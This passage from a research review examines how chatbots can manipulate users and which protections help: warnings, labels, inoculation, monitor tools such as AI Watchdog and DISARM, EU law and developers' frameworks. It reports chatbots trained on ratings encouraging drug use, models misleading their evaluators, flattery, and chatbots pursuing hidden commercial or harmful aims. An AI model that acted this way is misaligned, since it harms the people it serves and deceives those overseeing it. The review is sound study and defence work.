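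Companies can also search real conversations for signs of harm. In 2026, Anthropic measured how often conversations with AI showed patterns that could disempower the user. Such a search can cover far more people than an experiment. But transcripts seldom include what the person did next, so researchers may see that a chatbot encouraged a bad decision without knowing whether the person made it.

The most serious weakness of the experiments by Williams and colleagues and by El and Zou is that both relied on simulated people. In most of the conversations in Williams and colleagues' study, the same small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, played both the chatbot and the person rating it. Training may therefore have found replies that Llama rated highly but a human would find absurd. This is less likely for flattery, since OpenAI and Cheng and colleagues found that real people did respond well to it.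 There is no comparable evidence that real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs.

Williams and colleagues say that repeating their experiment on the public would be expensive and hard to justify ethically. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions. Those people were evaluators rather than ordinary users, and the stakes were low. The 2% of susceptible users was a setting in the experiment, not an estimate of how many such people exist. A company that trains on its users' ratings could estimate that number by having independent reviewers read a sample of the replies that earned a thumbs-up and count how many gave bad advice.

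## What protects people from being influenced by AI, and how well?

Researchers have tested protections that don't depend on companies finding faults in their chatbots. Some prepare people before they talk to a chatbot, and others alert them during the conversation. Laws and company policies are meant to stop manipulation at its source, but it is harder to measure how much influence they prevent.

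### A warning before the conversation

The simplest protection is a warning a few sentences long. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can instruct a model to persuade or manipulate, in which case it may present only one side of an issue. In their first trial, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's starting position, or in a random direction if that position was near the middle of the scale. Control groups had the same conversations without the warning.

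The paper, which has not yet been peer reviewed, reports that warnings reduced opinion change by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. Measured in points, the reduction was only about a quarter. People without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points out of 100, and warnings reduced this by about 2.1 points. The 48% is higher because it averages percentages that Orchinik and Rand calculated separately for each topic and style of argument. But a quarter may be too low, because people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time even if nobody has argued with them, and a warning can't prevent that part of the change.

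In the second trial, also telling some people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference. Warnings may work less well on beliefs about facts, since knowing the AI's purpose did little to protect the conspiracy believers in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's experiment.

A good warning would make people resist false claims without making them resist true ones. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether warnings do this. They found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, but someone can trust AI in general and still dismiss a sound argument because of a warning.

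*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) shows that telling people an AI is biased against their party can make it less effective at correcting their mistaken beliefs. The study recruited 2,144 Americans who each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, tried to correct the belief in three exchanges. Beforehand, some people read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. This message made people argue more, and its strongest version weakened the correction by 28%. Among those who had held the mistaken belief strongly, 34% of the control group abandoned it completely, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest message.

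Democrats and Republicans were each warned that ChatGPT leaned towards the other side, and the warning's effect didn't differ significantly between them. A politician who doesn't want voters to hear a correction could therefore use such a warning whether or not it was true. A notice that mentioned bias without naming a side, and added that AI companies try to correct it, reduced persuasion significantly less. Orchinik and Rand's general wording might also reduce accurate persuasion less, but that needs testing.

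How much learning a warning prevents depends on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose someone has ten conversations with a chatbot, nine of which would each move her 10 points towards the truth and one of which would move her 10 points away from it. A warning that reduces every effect by a quarter would prevent 2.5 points of error, but also 22.5 points of learning.

Warnings may also be too weak to protect people fully. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people classified pictures of tissue by colour, as if diagnosing a disease, with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time, an example of the framing effect. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But people who worked with the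 AI still made more mistakes than people who worked alone.

### Why a label does less than a warning

Many lawmakers favour the simpler measure of labelling AI-made content, which the EU's AI Act requires in some cases. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label made no significant difference. Given the margin of error, the AI label could have reduced the effect by at most 1.7 points compared with no label, less than a fifth of the total.

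Other studies have found that labels do have an effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, reports that people are often more sceptical of a message when they know an AI wrote it. In one study, people were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from a lawyer, but only when they didn't know the source. Gallegos and colleagues may have found no effect partly because their label called the AI an expert. They also used factual arguments about policies on which few people had firm views. They suggest that a label might do more to weaken a message that imitates a personal, human style.

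Labeling an argument as machine-written doesn't reveal its author's aim, so it gives readers no particular reason to think the argument is one-sided. Orchinik and Rand's warning did give them a reason, which could explain why it worked better than labels, although no experiment here compared the two directly. This explanation would also fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that knowing advice came from an AI didn't protect people from its flattery.

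### Practising on weaker tricks

Inoculation is a more ambitious way to prepare people. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in 1961. Someone who has met a weakened form of a persuasive argument should find it easier to resist the full-strength version later. Recent versions teach people to recognise techniques such as scapegoating or presenting a false choice between two options. In one field experiment, researchers showed 90-second lessons like these to about 5.4 million YouTube users before a video.

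*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies. Inoculated people found misinformation less credible (d = -0.36) and true information more credible (d = 0.20), both modest effects. Inoculation had no clear effect on willingness to share misinformation.

The increase in trust in true information may not be reliable. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* notes that in some recent studies inoculation made people more inclined to call any statement false. In its own exploratory analysis, a lesson about accuracy helped people judge false arguments for delaying climate action, but not the three other kinds of statement tested. Recognising a trick may also not be enough to tell true from false. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes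 five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation made people better at spotting emotional manipulation, but improved their ability to tell true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

Most of this research used headlines and posts. A chatbot that persuades mainly with factual claims may not use any tricks that a short video could teach people to spot. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) therefore taught people how language models are trained. Participants acted as a model in training, first guessing the next word and later choosing the reply that would earn a higher reward. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then asked people in both groups to donate to charity, tried to get money from them for no stated cause, or steered them towards a "featured" hotel.

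Among the 274 participants, the tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of a group would otherwise have been persuaded, the tutorial would lower that share to about 37%, with a margin of error from 25% to almost 50%. The shares who gave to the charity and who gave in to the swindler both fell, but the groups were too small to measure either change reliably. Like a warning, the tutorial may protect people partly by making them harder to persuade of anything.

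### An antivirus for the mind

Harari proposed a different kind of protection in the 2018 conversation with Thompson. He imagined a personal AI that would watch everything its user reads and writes, learn her weaknesses, and block attempts to exploit them, as antivirus software blocks an infected file. If she wasted hours on funny cat videos, the AI would hide the next one and tell her that somebody had tried to hack her. Researchers have since built two early, much more modest versions.

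AI Watchdog is a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat window and barks when a separate language model detects a dark pattern, a design that steers people against their interests. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested it on 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a presentation. At ten points the chatbot used flattery, favoured a brand, claimed to have human memories, brought up a topic nobody had raised, or encouraged something harmful. The table shows how often people then accepted what the chatbot promoted.

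| Protection (30 people each) | Followed the steered advice |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| Live warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Of the four protections, only the dismissable warning did significantly better than no protection. The chatbot's praise led half of the control group, and 13% of those who got this warning, to choose a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than its rival. The differences between the four protections could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that a live warning works better than a briefing. The compliance rate measures only how often people followed steered advice, so it doesn't show whether the warning put people off good suggestions too.

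The warnings changed what people did without making them any better at pointing out the manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% never flagged one that contained a planned dark pattern, and the live warnings didn't increase flagging. Perhaps people saw no need to flag a message that AI Watchdog had already warned them about, but they also didn't report noticing more manipulation afterwards. Protections should therefore be judged by their effect on people's choices, since AI Watchdog would have seemed useless in a test of whether people could identify tricks. Flattery was especially effective. People followed 77% of the advice that came with it and flagged only 4% of those messages.

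The other tool, DISARM, produced a larger effect. Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about savings towards risky investments. After the third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked each manipulative reply, and people could click to see the tactic, how it might affect them and the hidden aim behind it. Belief in the statement the chatbot was promoting rose by 15.3 points without DISARM and by 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%.

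That figure shows what might be possible if a tool could see the chatbot's plan. The chatbot chose its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and DISARM read both. A real manipulator wouldn't share them. When Smith and colleagues asked a language model to find the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with human judges was barely better than chance (a kappa of at most 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two human judges agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.35 to 0.49. AI Watchdog could work from text because it looked for five fairly blatant patterns, but about a third of the alarms people saw in the dismissable version were false when measured against the script.

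Smith and colleagues also can't tell which part of DISARM produced the effect. The opening notice resembles Orchinik and Rand's warning and may account for much of it. People who used the tool made no attempt to resist in 40% of their messages, and they challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Smith and colleagues worry about creating a "protective honeypot", an interface that makes people feel safe enough to keep talking to a system they ought to leave.

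### Who guards the guard?

Harari's personal AI would need a complete record of its user's weaknesses, which is what a hacker would want. Somebody would also have to build it and pay for it, although Harari described it as neutral and serving only its user. Thompson asked whether governments would sponsor such systems or companies would subsidise them, and either could then influence what the system blocks. He also asked how the AI would distinguish a weakness from something the person really liked. Harari's example of cat videos is an easy case because he assumed the viewer wants to stop watching.

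Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest keeping the monitor separate from the company that runs the chatbot, since a company has little reason to expose problems with its own product. They used a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Outsiders could test such a monitor for bias, and a smaller model could run on the user's own device, so their conversations would stay there. In the experiment, however, the monitor ran on the researchers' system.

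A monitor built independently of the chatbot avoids one conflict of interest, but its maker may have others. A monitor trained on users' ratings might learn not to flag flattery. Monitors can also make mistakes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which a faulty monitor steered people away from accurate information. People who rely on a monitor because they can't judge the chatbot usually can't judge the monitor either, so independent testers would have to do it for them.

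### What European law forbids

All these tools leave the work of resisting to the user. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, instead bans certain systems outright. The ban on manipulation has several conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- It aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
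- It leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. It does not list loneliness as a vulnerability. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

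The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation covers effects as well as intentions, so a company can break the law without intending to manipulate anyone, for example if its system learns manipulation from users' ratings. The ban's condition of significant harm excludes many cases. An AI salesman that used a fake countdown to sell a £400 mattress would deceive the customer, but her loss might not count as significant, although the Act's preamble allows for harm that accumulates over time. It would be even harder to apply the ban to a chatbot that changed someone's vote with carefully selected true facts, since it is unclear what harm the voter has suffered. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people free to decide.

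It would also be hard to prove that an influence changed people's decisions. As with the government letters, comparing groups can show how many people decided differently because of it, but seldom which ones. The ban covers effects on groups as well as individuals, so this evidence might be enough. But the company usually holds the data, and only it can easily run the experiment.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses the most powerful models before they reach the public. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four kinds of large-scale risk, including harmful manipulation. American states have focused on companion chatbots. New York and California passed laws in 2025 that require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human,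 and California requires them for users known to be minors. The research on labels suggests that such reminders won't weaken a companion's influence much, though they may have other uses, such as prompting a teenager to take a break.

### What the developers have promised

The leading AI companies have treated manipulation differently in their safety frameworks, which define the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations. OpenAI's original framework tracked persuasion as one of four main risks, but the company dropped the category in April 2025 and left the matter to its rules for users and for how its models should behave. Anthropic's October 2024 policy mentioned highly persuasive models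 as a possible danger but set no threshold, because the company thought the ability was not yet understood well enough.

All three companies signed the European code in 2025, so OpenAI agreed to assess a risk it had just removed from its own list. Companies revise these frameworks often. Thresholds for catastrophic misuse would also exclude much of what the experiments found, and the flattering version of GPT-4o would not have come close to meeting one.

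### A duty of loyalty

In the conversation with Thompson, Tristan Harris proposed a more general rule, that a company should have a fiduciary duty to people if its systems let it learn more about them than they know about themselves. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. Lawyers have one because they know their clients' secrets and understand the law better than their clients do, so they could easily exploit them. They can lose their licence if they breach it. Harris compared Facebook to a priest who hears two billion people's confessions and makes his living by selling access to the confession booth.

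Harari objected that a client chooses his lawyer and knows what he is handing over, whereas a person filmed by a street camera may not know it is there. This is less of a problem for chatbots, which people open deliberately and confide in. Thompson said that a platform that told its users to log off and see their friends would lose business to one that didn't. A law that bound every company would remove that disadvantage, but directors would still have to reconcile the new duty with their duty to shareholders.

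The hardest problem is deciding what is in a user's interest. Harris suggested that a specialist in child development should help decide what a teenager sees after a dieting video, and he accepted that people would ask what right Facebook had to judge what is good for society. He replied that Facebook already shapes what two billion people think and feel, so it can't avoid the question. He is right, but a broad duty to do what is best for people could also give a company an excuse to steer them. Someone who asks an assistant for help with a risky career change may want just that help, but the company could design the assistant to persuade her to stay where she is.

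A narrower duty would forbid an assistant from serving anyone else's hidden goal at its user's expense. Nobody would have to define a good life to enforce it, and it would target hidden goals, the factor that mattered most in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues. An inspector with access to a company's systems could check for such goals by asking the assistant the same questions with and without its commercial instructions and comparing the advice. This test would miss any bias the assistant picked up in training, because that bias would affect both sets of answers.
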